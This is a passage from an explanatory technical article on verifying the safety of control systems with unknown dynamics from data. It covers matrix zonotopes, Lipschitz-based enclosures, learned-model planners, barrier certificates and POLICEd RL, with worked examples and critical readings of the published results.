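In general, the condition is (X₊ − W₋)N = 0, where the columns of N span the vectors that D maps to zero. Alanwar and colleagues add this condition to the matrix zonotope as linear equations on its coefficients. The result, a *constrained matrix zonotope*, contains exactly the models that fit the data and the noise limit.

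This difference can determine whether a safety proof succeeds. If the forbidden region began at 1.02, we could prove the first step safe using the exact set, since the highest next state is 1.0075. The proof would fail with the plain matrix zonotope, which allows a next state of 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.035.

An engineer can add other knowledge in the same way, such as a limit on one weight or the fact that two parts of the machine do not affect each other. This shrinks the set further, but the proof depends on that knowledge too.

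### When the noise limit is wrong

Suppose the true value of a is 0.8, so the noise was 0.05 in the first observation and −0.05 in the second. An engineer who wrongly assumes a noise limit of 0.02 and has only the first observation concludes that a lies between 0.83 and 0.87. This range excludes the true value, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

This can produce a false proof of safety. For starting states between 0.9 and 1.1, the calculation gives a next state between 0.727 and 0.977. If every state below 0.7 were forbidden, the engineer would conclude that the first step is safe. But from 0.9, with noise of −0.05, the real system moves to 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.67, which is forbidden.

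With a limit of 0.02, the second observation requires a to lie between 0.765 and 0.785, which does not overlap with the first observation's range of 0.83 to 0.87. No linear model fits both observations within that limit, so at least one of the assumptions is false. The noise may be larger than assumed, the system may not be linear, or it may have changed between observations. A single faulty measurement can also leave the set empty. Some methods therefore ignore up to a chosen number of measurements, but they must assume that no more than that number are faulty.

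Only the constrained set gives this warning, because the plain formula returns a matrix zonotope however badly the data and the noise limit conflict. Here it returns the interval 0.778 to 0.802, which looks like a precise estimate.

A nonempty set of consistent models does not confirm the noise limit either. With a limit of 0.06, both observations are consistent with values of a from 0.79 to 0.805, a range that includes the true value. But the method also applies the limit to future noise. If the real noise can reach 0.1, the system can move from 1.1 to 0.98, which is outside the enclosure's upper end of about 0.946. More data may reveal such an error, but only if the recordings happen to include noise above the assumed limit and no model can fit all the data within that limit.

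### Tests on a five-state system

Most of the published tests use variants of one simulated system with five states. Its one action stays between 9.75 and 10.25, every state starts between 0.9 and 1.1, and the noise in each state is at most 0.005. The 2020 paper by Alanwar and colleagues used 65 transitions, and the later paper used 30, from three runs of ten steps each. In both papers, the enclosures computed from data contained the true reachable sets, as the theorem guarantees.

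The constrained method produced smaller sets but took much longer. On a laptop, the plain method took about 0.008 seconds, nearly as fast as a calculation with the true model. The constrained method took 12.5 seconds, or 19.5 seconds with added knowledge about which states affect each other.

Alanwar and colleagues also compared their matrix zonotope method with two alternatives. Ordinary system identification, with an uncertainty of two standard deviations, produced larger sets. Reachset conformance builds a model whose reachable sets contain all the recorded measurements, but it cannot guarantee that those sets will contain future measurements. The matrix zonotope method guarantees this, though its sets were conservative in that comparison, where the noise was up to 0.03.

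### Better experiments and smaller sets

Xie, Raimondo and colleagues measured the conservatism on a version of this system with three actions. They collected 60 transitions and computed the reachable set after six steps. With random actions and the pseudoinverse, the enclosure had 64 times the volume of the set computed from the true model. The system has five dimensions, so the enclosure was about 2.3 times as wide in a typical direction.

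They reduced this in two ways, first by choosing more informative actions during data collection. In the scalar example, an observation from state 1 leaves a range of 0.2 for a, while an observation from state 2 leaves a range of 0.1, because the same noise matters less when the state is larger. With several states, a good experiment must produce large movements in every direction. At each step, the method picks the action that most reduces the trace of (DDᵀ)⁻¹, which is large when the data contain little information about some direction. It doesn't need to know A or B to do this. Choosing actions this way reduced the volume to 42 times that of the true set.

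The second improvement was a different right inverse, which minimizes the total size of the generators. This reduced the volume to 17 times that of the true set, or about 1.8 times as wide in a typical direction. In the scalar example, this right inverse does not use the first observation and puts *a* between 0.725 and 0.825, a range of 0.1 instead of 0.12.

Smaller generators do not guarantee that the new reachable sets lie inside the old ones, although Xie and colleagues conclude that they always do. In the scalar example, the new range includes 0.725, while the old range starts at 0.73. Both ranges contain the true value, so an engineer can safely use their overlap.

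Choosing informative actions could also be dangerous, because the method limits the actions but not the states. The machine could enter the forbidden region while it collects the data for the safety proof.

### Faster calculations with constrained sets

Xie, Fawzy and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory*, tried to combine the speed of the plain method with the smaller sets of the constrained one. They first studied how much the noise can change the models in a set. Their measure is the angle Θ by which it can rotate the combinations of states and actions that influence the next state. If C is the centre of the model set, then

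sin Θ ≤ (μ₁ + … + μ_p) / (σ_min(C) − γ₁ − … − γ_p),

where γ_i is the size of generator i, μ_i is the size of the part that can cause rotation, and σ_min(C) is the smallest singular value of C. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive. It explains why stronger signals help: doubling all the recorded states and actions while the noise stays the same halves every generator. The containment proof does not need this bound.

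The bound also gets worse as generators accumulate, so they looked for a set with fewer generators. To build their *nullspace matrix zonotope*, they take the coefficients that satisfy the constraints, enclose them in an ordinary zonotope and discard the constraints. In the scalar example, the allowed noise pairs lie on a line segment, so a single generator describes them exactly. For five states, one action and independent noise in each state, the new set has 30 generators regardless of the recording's length. The plain and constrained sets each have 150 generators for 30 transitions and 250 for 50.

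They tested the methods on the five-state system with much larger noise, up to 1.5 in one state. These are the times to compute the reachable set at the fifth step, in seconds:

| Method | 30 transitions | 50 transitions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain matrix zonotope | 0.0065 | 0.0091 |
| Constrained matrix zonotope | 145.73 | 344.36 |
| Nullspace matrix zonotope | 0.0035 | 0.0048 |
| Exact multiplication | 5.281 | 95.571 |

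The new method was about 42,000 times faster than the constrained method with 30 transitions and 72,000 times faster with 50. With 30 transitions, its reachable set was slightly larger than the constrained method's and much smaller than the plain method's. With 50 transitions, the researchers capped each reachable set at 1,000 generators to keep the calculation manageable, and the new method's set was then smaller than the constrained method's as well.

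Another test used a system that switches between two linear rules when one state crosses zero. The real system settles down, and so did the new method's enclosure, but the plain method's enclosure kept growing.

### Barrier certificates for a set of models

All these enclosures cover a fixed number of steps. *Data-Driven Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (Oumer, Alanwar and Zamani, 2025) instead looks for a barrier certificate that works for every model in the set and so covers all future time.

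Their first version treats each unknown weight as a variable. With five states and one action, the condition on B then involves 41 variables, and the search was too demanding beyond two states. The second version uses only the central model, with weights A_c and B_c, and adds the difference between it and the other models to the noise. The condition becomes

B(A_c x + B_c u + d) ≤ B(x)

for every allowed action u, every combined disturbance d, and every state x in a bounded domain outside the forbidden region. This involves only 11 variables. The price is a larger disturbance, because d must cover the differences between models at the most extreme states in the domain. In the five-state test, d could be as large as 2.173 in each state, although the states started near 1.

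Oumer and colleagues report a polynomial certificate for a two-state system and another, of degree five, for the five-state system, but no polynomial can meet their conditions exactly in either example. The scalar system with a = 0.8 shows why. Noise can take the state from 0 to any value up to 0.1 in one step and back to 0 in the next. B may not rise on either step, so it must be constant between 0 and 0.1. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so it cannot be positive in the forbidden region and zero or negative at the start. Both published examples have a resting point inside the domain, and the same argument applies there. The reported polynomials can therefore satisfy the conditions only approximately, within the solver's numerical tolerance.

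A weaker condition avoids the problem by requiring only that a state with B ≤ 0 is always followed by another state with B ≤ 0. In the scalar example, B(x) = (x + 0.6)(x − 1.1) meets this condition for every a between 0.75 and 0.825. It is zero or negative exactly on the invariant interval from −0.6 to 1.1, so it proves that the system never reaches 1.2.

### Sensor errors, changing machines and curved dynamics

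So far, noise has affected only the machine's motion, and the engineer could measure its state exactly. Sensor errors are harder to handle because the true weights multiply the error in each recorded state. To keep the guarantee, Alanwar and colleagues must assume a limit on a quantity that depends on the unknown matrix A. They also offer a practical method that needs only a limit on the sensor error. In their test, this method gave the smallest enclosure and still contained the true reachable set, but it is guaranteed to do so only if the data include the most extreme errors.

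The weights must also stay constant while the engineer collects the data. After that, they may change from step to step as long as they remain in the model set, because the propagation formula applies the whole set at every step. If wear raises a from 0.8 to 0.95 after the recordings end, the proof no longer holds. Starting from 1.1, with noise of 0.1 at each step, the system would pass 1.2 on the third step. The engineer might detect the change from new recordings, but not from the old proof.

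Linearity is the strongest assumption. A rule that sends 1 to 0.85, 2 to 1.55 and 1.1 to 1.3 fits both observations in the scalar example, yet it takes the system into the forbidden region in one step. When Alanwar and colleagues applied the linear method to a simulated chemical reactor with nonlinear dynamics, the computed set did not contain the reachable set.

The method also works if the next state is a polynomial in the states and actions, because a polynomial is a weighted sum of terms such as x₁² and x₁u₂. The engineer can add these terms to D and compute a set of possible weights as before, but must know an upper bound on the polynomial's degree. Alanwar and colleagues did this for a system with two states, using 140 transitions. For other nonlinear systems, their method requires a Lipschitz constant.

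## Unknown nonlinear dynamics with a limit on how fast they change

Most machines have nonlinear dynamics. Tilting a drone changes the direction of its thrust, and air drag more than doubles when speed doubles. Engineers who cannot write an equation for these dynamics may still know a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the next state can change for a given change in the current state. With L, even scattered observations can give upper and lower bounds on the unknown function.

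### An enclosure from scattered samples

Suppose a system with one state variable follows x′ = f(x), where f is unknown but has the Lipschitz constant L = 1. For any state x and any sampled state xᵢ,

|f(x) − f(xᵢ)| ≤ L·|x − xᵢ|.

Suppose an engineer has seen the system move from 1 to 0.8 and from 2 to 1.4, and knows that the next state f(x) changes by at most 1 per unit change in x. The state 1.4 is 0.4 away from the first sample, so f(1.4) lies between 0.4 and 1.2. It is 0.6 away from the second, so f(1.4) also lies between 0.8 and 2.0. Together, these limits put f(1.4) between 0.8 and 1.2. Further samples can only narrow this interval or leave it unchanged.

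The same calculation works for a set of states. If the current state is between 1.3 and 1.5, the next state lies between 0.7 and 1.3. Repeating the calculation from each new interval encloses the reachable set over time.

As with a noise limit, the data sometimes show that the assumed constant is too small. If the system had moved from 2 to 1.9, the two ranges for f(1.4) would be 0.4 to 1.2 and 1.3 to 2.5, which do not overlap.

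*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) extends the enclosure to noisy data. Each end moves outwards by the sum of the largest disturbance, the largest error in the measured output, and L times the largest error in the measured state. With no disturbance and sensor errors of up to 0.01, the interval for f(1.4) grows to 0.78–1.22.

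They also tested how much such an enclosure can rule out. They recorded simulated vehicles steering towards the centre of their group, then checked 20 new trajectories in which the vehicles steered away from it. With few samples, the enclosure was too loose to rule out any of the 20 trajectories. It ruled out more of them as the number of samples rose from 16 to 208.

In the nonlinear version of the matrix-zonotope method of Alanwar and colleagues, the enclosure of the next state has three parts besides the noise:

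- a linear model fitted to the data, which can move a whole zonotope at once;
- a residual set, which contains the differences between the linear model and the observations;
- a covering term, which allows for states between the samples. It is a Lipschitz constant times the covering radius, the greatest distance from any state in the region to the nearest sample.

Suppose the engineer has also seen the system move from 0 to 0.1. The line 0.15 + 0.65x passes through one observation and lies 0.05 above the other two, so the residual set runs from −0.05 to 0. Between 0 and 2, the covering radius is 0.5. If the slope of f always lies between 0.4 and 0.9, the residual changes by at most 0.25 per unit, so the covering term is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. At 1.5 the line gives 1.125, so the next state lies between 1.125 − 0.05 − 0.125 = 0.95 and 1.125 + 0.125 = 1.25.

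The constant in this calculation limits how fast the residual changes, not how fast f changes. If the engineer knew only that L = 1, the slope of f could be −1 and the residual could change by 1.65 per unit. The covering term would then be 0.825, and the enclosure would be wider than without the linear model.

### The number of samples

Suppose L = 2, each state variable runs from −1 to 1, and the engineer wants to predict every next state to within 0.1. Every state must then lie within 0.05 of a sample. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.1. Twenty cubes span each axis, so a system with n state variables needs 20ⁿ samples. No arrangement needs fewer, because the cubes must cover the whole region.

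| State variables | Samples needed | Recording time at 1,000 samples per second |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 400 | 0.4 seconds |
| 6 | 64 million | 18 hours |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 130,000 years |

Halving the permitted error multiplies these numbers by 4, 64 and 4,096. Actions also count as dimensions if the next state depends on them, so a drone with six state variables and six actions belongs in the last row.

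An engineer can need fewer samples by learning a model and applying the Lipschitz constant to the model's error. If the model is nearly exact at the samples and its error has a constant of 0.2, each sample covers a cube with sides of 1. Covering twelve dimensions then takes only 2¹² = 4,096 samples. It also helps to know that some variables have no effect, or to keep the system near the existing samples so that they don't have to cover the whole space.

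### Planning where the model can be trusted

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, combine a learned model with a planner that stays near the data. They train a neural network g to predict the next state from the current state and action. They know its error at every training point, and the Lipschitz constant of f − g limits how much the error can grow between those points. Everywhere in a domain D, the error is therefore at most

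ε = L·b + e,

where e is the largest error at a training point in D and b is the greatest distance from any point in D to the nearest training point. In a one-variable illustration, L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, which gives ε = 0.186.

The trusted domain D consists of balls of radius r around the training points, leaving out points where the model is unusually inaccurate. The planner must keep the real system inside D, where the bound holds. If a planned point is in D and at least ε from its edge, the real system stays in D, because it lands within ε of that point. If L is below 1 and r is greater than e/(1 − L), then r is greater than ε. The planner then only has to check that each planned point lies within r − ε of some training point.

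Small errors could still add up over a long trajectory. To prevent this, the controller measures the actual state at each step and chooses the action that, according to the model, leads to the next planned state. The real system lands within ε of that state, so the tracking error has the same limit after a thousand steps as after one.

This correction works only if the action has at least as many dimensions as the state. It may also need an action beyond the machine's limits. The planner therefore uses Lipschitz constants for two parts of the network to bound the size of the correction. It accepts a step only if the correction is possible and every state within ε of the plan is free of obstacles. If the same correction can hold the system at the goal, the guarantee has no time limit.

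Knuth and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on a system with two state variables, a drone with six, and a robot arm with seven joints. They compared it with a planner that used a learned model and the same kind of correction but ignored the trusted domain.

| System | Training samples | Constant for the model's error | Bound ε | Worst tracking error | Worst error with ordinary planner |
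|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-variable system | 9,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Drone | 9 million | 0.216 | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153.26 |
| Robot arm | 2,475 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |

These figures come from 70, 100 and 25 runs. The tracking error never exceeded the bound. Both the trusted domain and the correction were necessary. On the two-variable system, trajectories planned within the trusted domain drifted by 12.84 on average when the controller did not correct them.

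The drone's nine million samples are sparse in 12 dimensions, where a grid of that many points would have fewer than four per axis. The drone's bound is small mainly because the model's error changes slowly.

In tests with obstacles, the drone followed 500 different plans without a collision. The arm followed 20 plans, using a model trained on 15,266 samples. Its worst tracking error was 0.107, just under the bound of 0.111. The arm's collision check examined only random positions within ε of the plan, so it did not prove that those paths were clear of obstacles.

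### An F-16 learning during a dive

A damaged aircraft may not have time to collect thousands of samples. In *Learning How to Reach, Swim, Walk and Fly in One Trial*, Djeumou and Topcu (2021) instead combine data from the current flight with "side information", facts about the dynamics that the engineers already know.

Their method builds on *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020), which models the state's rate of change as f(x) + G(x)u, where x is the state, u is the action, and f and G are unknown. Each measurement limits the possible values of f and G at one state. The method uses Lipschitz constants to extend those limits to other states, where it intersects them with limits from other measurements. This gives a set of possible rates of change at every state, which the method uses to enclose the states reachable in the next short time step.

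Side information makes the enclosure smaller. Djeumou and colleagues give the example of a unicycle, whose state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. Its motion depends on its heading but not its position. An engineer who knows this has to sample one dimension instead of three, which takes 20 samples instead of 8,000 at 20 samples per axis.

Djeumou and Topcu tested their method on a simulated F-16 with 13 state variables and four control inputs, diving towards the ground. The algorithm had the standard equations for a rigid body, which describe how gravity and rotation affect the aircraft's motion. The aerodynamic forces were unknown, so it had to learn during the dive what the controls did. It kept the aircraft from crashing, while the simulator's own controller and a standard system-identification method did not.

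This did not prove safety, because the algorithm chooses actions by optimising one trajectory inside the enclosure and does not require the whole enclosure to stay above the ground. Their theorem limits how much worse those actions can be, on a given cost function, than the best actions with known dynamics. It also assumes valid Lipschitz constants, but the researchers estimated the F-16's constants from 1,000 data points and acknowledge that such estimates weaken the guarantees.

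The method can depend heavily on side information. In simulations of a swimming robot and a running robot, the algorithm failed unless it was given the robot's mass distribution, because the enclosures were otherwise too large.

### States that are certainly within reach

A pilot in a damaged aircraft also needs to know which runways are still within reach. An ordinary enclosure is not enough, because it may include places the aircraft cannot get to. *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Ornik, 2019) computes a set of states the aircraft can certainly reach, although it may omit some other reachable states.

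Ornik assumes that the pilot knows the exact dynamics at the current state and Lipschitz constants for f and G. At every other state, the method finds the velocities that every system consistent with this knowledge can produce. The true system can therefore follow any trajectory that uses only those velocities.

Suppose position x changes at the rate f(x) + G(x)u, with u between −1 and 1. At x = 0, f is 0 and G is 1, and both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. At a distance x from the start, f could be as low as −0.1x and G as low as 1 − 0.1x, so the highest guaranteed speed is 1 − 0.2x. Within five seconds, the system can certainly reach 5(1 − e⁻¹), or about 3.16. However long the system runs, this method cannot guarantee that it will reach 5.

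A safety proof uses the opposite extreme, the highest possible speed. That speed is 1 + 0.2x, so the system can get no farther than 5(e − 1), or about 8.59, in five seconds. It therefore can't reach an obstacle at 9 in that time. It can certainly reach a runway at 3, but may or may not be able to reach one at 6.

Ornik also assumes that the system has as many independent actions as state variables. The guarantee is that some sequence of actions reaches the runway, but the pilot still has to find that sequence.

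### Estimating the constant from data

All these calculations need a constant at least as large as the true one. The slope between two noise-free samples is the difference between their outputs divided by the distance between their inputs. The steepest slope observed is only a lower bound on the true constant. For the samples that missed the narrow spike described earlier, the steepest slope is 0.5.

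The location of the samples matters too. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 1.5 sin(q), whose constant is 1.5, its slope at q = 0. If all the samples lie between 1 and 2, no observed slope exceeds about 0.81, however many samples there are. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate the constant by fitting a smooth distribution to the observed slopes and finding where its upper tail effectively ends. They must assume that the sampled region includes the steepest part of the function.

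Knuth and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They draw many batches of sample pairs and record the steepest slope in each batch.
2. They fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. It gives the probability that a maximum is at most w as exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w below γ, and 1 above it. The upper limit γ is their estimate of the constant.
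3. They run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how well the fitted curve matches the maxima. If the match is poor, the procedure fails.
4. They add a margin so that the result exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability.

In the experiments, this probability was 0.975 for each of the three constants the planner needs, or about 0.927 for all three together. The second figure is the probability that all three estimates are large enough, in which case the guarantee covers every run. It is not a per-run probability, because a single constant that is too small voids the guarantee for all runs.

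The probability also depends on the samples being independent, and the theory behind it is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The fit test gave p-values between 0.37 and 0.58, so it did not reject the distribution fitted to the maxima, but this does not confirm that the distribution is correct.

The arm experiment in the table probably does not fully meet these conditions. Its data came from an expert's trajectories and points close to them, so the samples are unlikely to be independent. The procedure also calls for many large batches, but Knuth and colleagues estimated the constant from 275 samples, enough for only 137 pairs that share no sample.

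### When the data are noisy

Noise can make observed slopes far too steep. If two states are 0.0001 apart and noise makes their measurements differ by 0.01, the observed slope is 100. For the same noise, the slope grows without limit as the states get closer.

Jin and colleagues correct for measurement noise by subtracting the largest possible total error from the difference in outputs and adding it to the distance between inputs. Suppose two outputs differ by 0.05 and their inputs by 0.01, with an error of up to 0.01 in each measurement. The raw slope is 5, but the corrected slope is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.01 + 0.02) = 1, which is again a lower bound on the true constant.

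They argue that with enough data their estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. However, the theorem they cite limits only the share of pairs that violate the estimate. For example, 691 independent samples would give 99.9% confidence that fewer than 1% of pairs violate it. Those pairs could still be much steeper than the estimate, and a safety proof has to cover them.

*Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning of Unknown Underactuated Stochastic Systems* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2022) applied the earlier slope-based method to three noisy systems: a simulated drone, a real drone and a real wheeled robot. For all three, the fitted distribution had no upper limit, so the estimated constant was infinite and planning was impossible.

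The researchers therefore bounded the model's error directly instead of estimating its slope. They trained a second network to predict the largest error at each state and action, then used extreme value theory to estimate how far the real error might exceed that prediction. The new method also works for machines with fewer actions than state variables. It requires five statistical estimates, each at 99% confidence, which gives about 95% confidence that all five hold. It also assumes the noise has a finite limit.

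The tracking error stayed within its bound in every run on all three systems. The wheeled robot completed 24 runs among barrels without a collision, and its planner avoided a patch of rough ground where the predicted error was larger. When the researchers checked the planned path for obstacles without allowing for tracking error, the robot hit a barrel in 40% of runs.

### Constants from physics

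Physical knowledge can supply a constant without sampling. Gravity gives a pendulum of length ℓ an angular acceleration of −(g/ℓ) sin θ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. This changes by at most g/ℓ per radian. An engineer who knows only that the pendulum is at least half a metre long can use 9.81/0.5, or about 19.6, as a guaranteed upper limit. As Ornik notes, the constants do not have to be tight. But if the pendulum can hit a wall, its speed changes almost instantly on impact, and there may be no useful constant.

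The constants for Knuth and colleagues' planner are harder to certify. Two of the three describe a network whose weights are known, so a program can in principle compute rigorous limits, although the tight method they considered could not handle networks as large as theirs. The third describes the difference between the network and the unknown dynamics. Adding a constant for the dynamics to one for the network gives a valid limit, but the sum does not depend on how closely the two agree. If each constant is 1, the sum is 2, but the planner needs a value below 1.

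## Shaping the policy near the forbidden region: POLICEd RL

A system must pass through the states next to the forbidden region before it can enter. If the policy pushes the system back from all of those states, its behaviour elsewhere does not matter for safety, and the engineer training it needs to know much less about the dynamics. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) applies this idea to reinforcement learning for a robot whose equations are unknown.

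In POLICEd RL, the robot or a simulator of it can be run from any state. The state s changes at the rate f(s, a), where a is the action and f is unknown but free of noise. The policy must keep Cs ≤ d, where C is a list of weights, one for each state variable, and d is the limit. For a drone that must stay below 100 metres, C picks out the altitude and d is 100. The *buffer* contains every state with Cs between d − r and d. If r is 5, the drone's buffer is the layer of air between 95 and 100 metres.

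The buffer contains infinitely many states, so nobody can test them all. Bouvier and colleagues arrange matters so that testing its corners is enough.

### Making a network affine in one region

A function is *affine* if it is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A ReLU network is affine in pieces, with a bend wherever the input to one of its neurons changes sign. In *POLICE*, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) showed how to keep every bend out of a chosen convex region with finitely many corners. The input to a first-layer neuron is affine, so its value at any point in the region is a weighted average of its values at the corners. If it has the same sign at all the corners, it has that sign throughout the region. When this holds for every neuron in the first layer, the layer is affine on the region, so the same argument applies to the next layer.

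The method makes the signs agree by adding a constant to the neuron's input. Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1 and a neuron computes max(0, x − 0.3). Its input is −0.3 at one corner and 0.7 at the other, so the neuron bends at 0.3. Adding 0.3 turns it into max(0, x), which equals x throughout the region.

The method recalculates these constants at every training step, which made training 1.4 to 6.6 times slower in Balestriero and LeCun's measurements. After training, the constants become part of the network, so it runs as fast as any other network of its size.

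POLICE makes the policy affine in the buffer but does not choose its weights, as Bouvier (2024) explains in *An Overview of "POLICEd RL"*. An affine policy could still steer the state into the forbidden region, so training has to find weights that make the policy push the state back.

### The condition at the corners

The robot's dynamics are rarely affine, so Bouvier and colleagues measure how far they are from affine inside the buffer. An *approximation measure* ε is any number for which some affine model As + Ba + c satisfies

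|C f(s, a) − C(As + Ba + c)| ≤ ε

for every state s in the buffer and every allowed action a. Here C f(s, a) is the rate at which Cs changes. For the drone, this is its climb rate, and ε limits the error in the climb rate that the model predicts.

Training continues until the policy μ meets the *repulsion condition* at every corner v of the buffer:

C f(v, μ(v)) ≤ −2ε.

If ε is 0.5 metres per second, the drone must descend at 1 metre per second or faster at every corner. The proof then runs as follows:

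1. At each corner, the true rate is at most −2ε. The affine model is off by at most ε, so the model's rate there is at most −ε.
2. Inside the buffer, both the policy and the model are affine, so the model's rate under the policy is an affine function of the state. Every state in the buffer is a weighted average of the corners, and the model's rate at that state is the same weighted average of the corner rates. It is therefore at most −ε throughout the buffer.
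3. The true rate differs from the model's by at most ε, so it is at most zero throughout the buffer.
4. To reach d from below, Cs would have to increase somewhere inside the buffer. By step 3 it cannot, so the system never reaches the forbidden region.

The engineer doesn't need to know A, B or c, only that some affine model has an error of at most ε. An engineer who has the model can skip step 1 and check that the model's rate is at most −ε at each corner, which is an easier condition to meet.

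This guarantee has no time limit, but it assumes that the other state variables stay within the ranges used to build the buffer. It also has no margin for noise, because a drone just below 100 metres may have a climb rate of exactly zero, and a slight gust would then carry it over the limit.

### Jumping over the buffer

A digital controller acts at intervals, so a fast system could cross the buffer between two decisions. For discrete time, Bouvier and colleagues therefore also require that Cs increase by at most r in one step from any safe state. Any step into the forbidden region would then have to start in the buffer, where Cs cannot increase. A drone that climbs at up to 10 metres per second and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds needs a buffer at least 1 metre deep. At the corners, Cs must now fall by at least 2ε times the length of a time step.

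The buffer must also be wide enough. In the paper's first example, a point moves around a unit square towards a target at (0.9, 0.9). It can move up to 0.1 along each axis per step. A wall runs from (0.4, 0.7) to (1, 0.7), and the point must not cross it from below. The buffer is 0.1 deep, as the condition requires, but it is no wider than the wall. A point at (0.39, 0.65) is just outside the buffer, and one diagonal step takes it through the wall to (0.49, 0.75). The trained policy might never take that step, but the theorem does not rule it out, because it applies to a buffer that spans the whole square.

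### What happens if ε is too small

Bouvier and colleagues estimate ε by fitting an affine model to random samples of states and actions in the buffer with least squares, then measuring the model's errors. Least squares does not bound the error between samples, so the estimate can be too small, as can Lipschitz constants estimated from data.

Suppose sampling gives an ε of 0.7 but the smallest valid value is 0.9. Training stops once the rate at every corner is −1.4 or lower. The model's rate at the corners may then be as high as −1.4 + 0.9 = −0.5, and the true rate elsewhere in the buffer may be as high as −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4. The system could therefore move towards the forbidden region at up to 0.4, twice the error in ε.

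For example, the rate might be −1.4 at every corner but rise to 0.4 on the boundary of the forbidden region, halfway between two corners. A system at that point crosses the boundary immediately, even though every corner passes the test.

The paper notes that its guarantees fail if the estimate of ε is too low, and leaves finding an upper bound in high dimensions to future work. Bouvier says the team usually uses an upper bound on ε. Any number larger than a valid ε is also valid, but it requires a stronger push at the corners, which the robot may not be able to produce. A known Lipschitz constant for the model's error, together with the samples, would give a certified bound.

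The buffer's depth r has the same weakness when it comes from samples.

### The pendulum

The first realistic test was a simulated pole balanced on a cart. The state consists of the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity. The policy pushes the cart.

The constraint covered by the theorem limits the angular velocity. While the pole leans between 0.1 and 0.2 radians (about 6 to 11 degrees), it must not be falling further. Sampling gave an ε of about 0.7 and a buffer depth of about 1.03 radians per second. The angular acceleration must therefore be −1.4 or lower at each of the buffer's 16 corners. The paper gives this condition as an angular acceleration of at most zero, which would not be enough at the corners.

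The POLICEd policy met the repulsion condition and earned the maximum reward after 1,180 episodes. Bouvier and colleagues trained an ordinary network the same way, with the same penalties, but it never met the condition everywhere in the buffer.

The guarantee is narrow because an upright pole can only enter this range of angles by falling, which already violates the constraint. The theorem therefore covers a pole that starts within the range and is already swinging back up.

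In practice, an engineer would want the pole never to lean beyond 0.2 radians. Bouvier and colleagues could only test whether their policy achieved this. It kept the pole up from a wider range of starting angles and velocities than the ordinary network did. No policy can succeed from every start, since a pole that starts at 0.2 radians and is falling outward will pass the limit whatever the cart does.

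### The robot arm

The second test used a simulated arm with seven joints. Its hand had to reach a target just below a forbidden block. The state has ten variables: the seven joint angles and the hand's three coordinates. Bouvier and colleagues trained their policy with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compared it with three alternatives:

- TD3 without the affine buffer;
- CPO, which limits the average cost of violations;
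- PPO-Barrier, which learns a barrier certificate along with the policy.

They ran each trained policy for 500 episodes and also tested versions trained without penalties for entering the block.

| Method | Reached the target | Reached it without a violation | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% |
| TD3 | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| CPO | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% |
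| PPO-Barrier | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| POLICEd RL, no penalties | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| TD3, no penalties | 99.8% | 48.8% | 53.4% |

CPO's 89.9% is less impressive than it looks, because its arm almost never reached the target. The paper claims a 40% margin in completing the task safely, but POLICEd RL's lead over PPO-Barrier, the closest competitor, is 7.2 percentage points. Without penalties, the POLICEd policy entered the block in most episodes, which confirms that an affine policy is not safe by itself.

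The perfect score comes from testing, and on their own, 500 episodes without a violation give 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 0.6%. The theorem would give a stronger guarantee, but it covers a single flat boundary and the block has six faces. Bouvier and colleagues report no value of ε for the arm. They describe the buffer as surrounding the block on all sides, but by their coordinates both have their bottom face at a height of 0.57, so there is no buffer between the block and the target at 0.5.

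### What training has to achieve

A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, which is 16 for the pendulum's four state variables, 1,024 for ten variables and more than a million for twenty. Balestriero and LeCun's training times do not reflect this growth because they used simplices, which generalise the triangle and have only n + 1 corners. A simplex drawn around a box-shaped buffer would also have few corners, but it would contain many more states, and ε would have to cover all of them.

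To test a corner, the training program places the robot there and observes one step. This is easy in a simulator but dangerous with a real robot, because some corners lie on the edge of the forbidden region. The guarantee applies only to the finished policy, and only on the system where the engineer tested the corners. If that system was a simulator, the proof does not cover any difference between it and the real robot.

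There may also be no safe policy to find. If a wind lifts the drone at 3 metres per second and its motors can push it down at only 2, no policy can meet the condition. Engineers who have a fitted affine model can use linear programming to check in advance whether a suitable affine policy exists within the robot's limits. Even if one exists, training may not converge to it.

Networks often squash or clip their outputs to keep actions within those limits, but either would make the policy nonlinear inside the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues instead penalise oversized actions during training. Checking the corners of the buffer is again enough, because if the actions there lie within a convex set of limits, so do the actions everywhere else in the buffer.

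### Constraints with inertia

The repulsion condition is practical only if the action directly affects the rate at which Cs changes. The *relative degree* of a constraint is the number of times one must differentiate Cs with respect to time before the action appears. A limit on a robot's position has relative degree 1 if the controller sets velocity and 2 if it sets acceleration. The car approaching a wall has relative degree 2 because the brakes directly change its speed, not its distance from the wall. To meet the repulsion condition, every car in the buffer would already have to be stationary or moving away from the wall.

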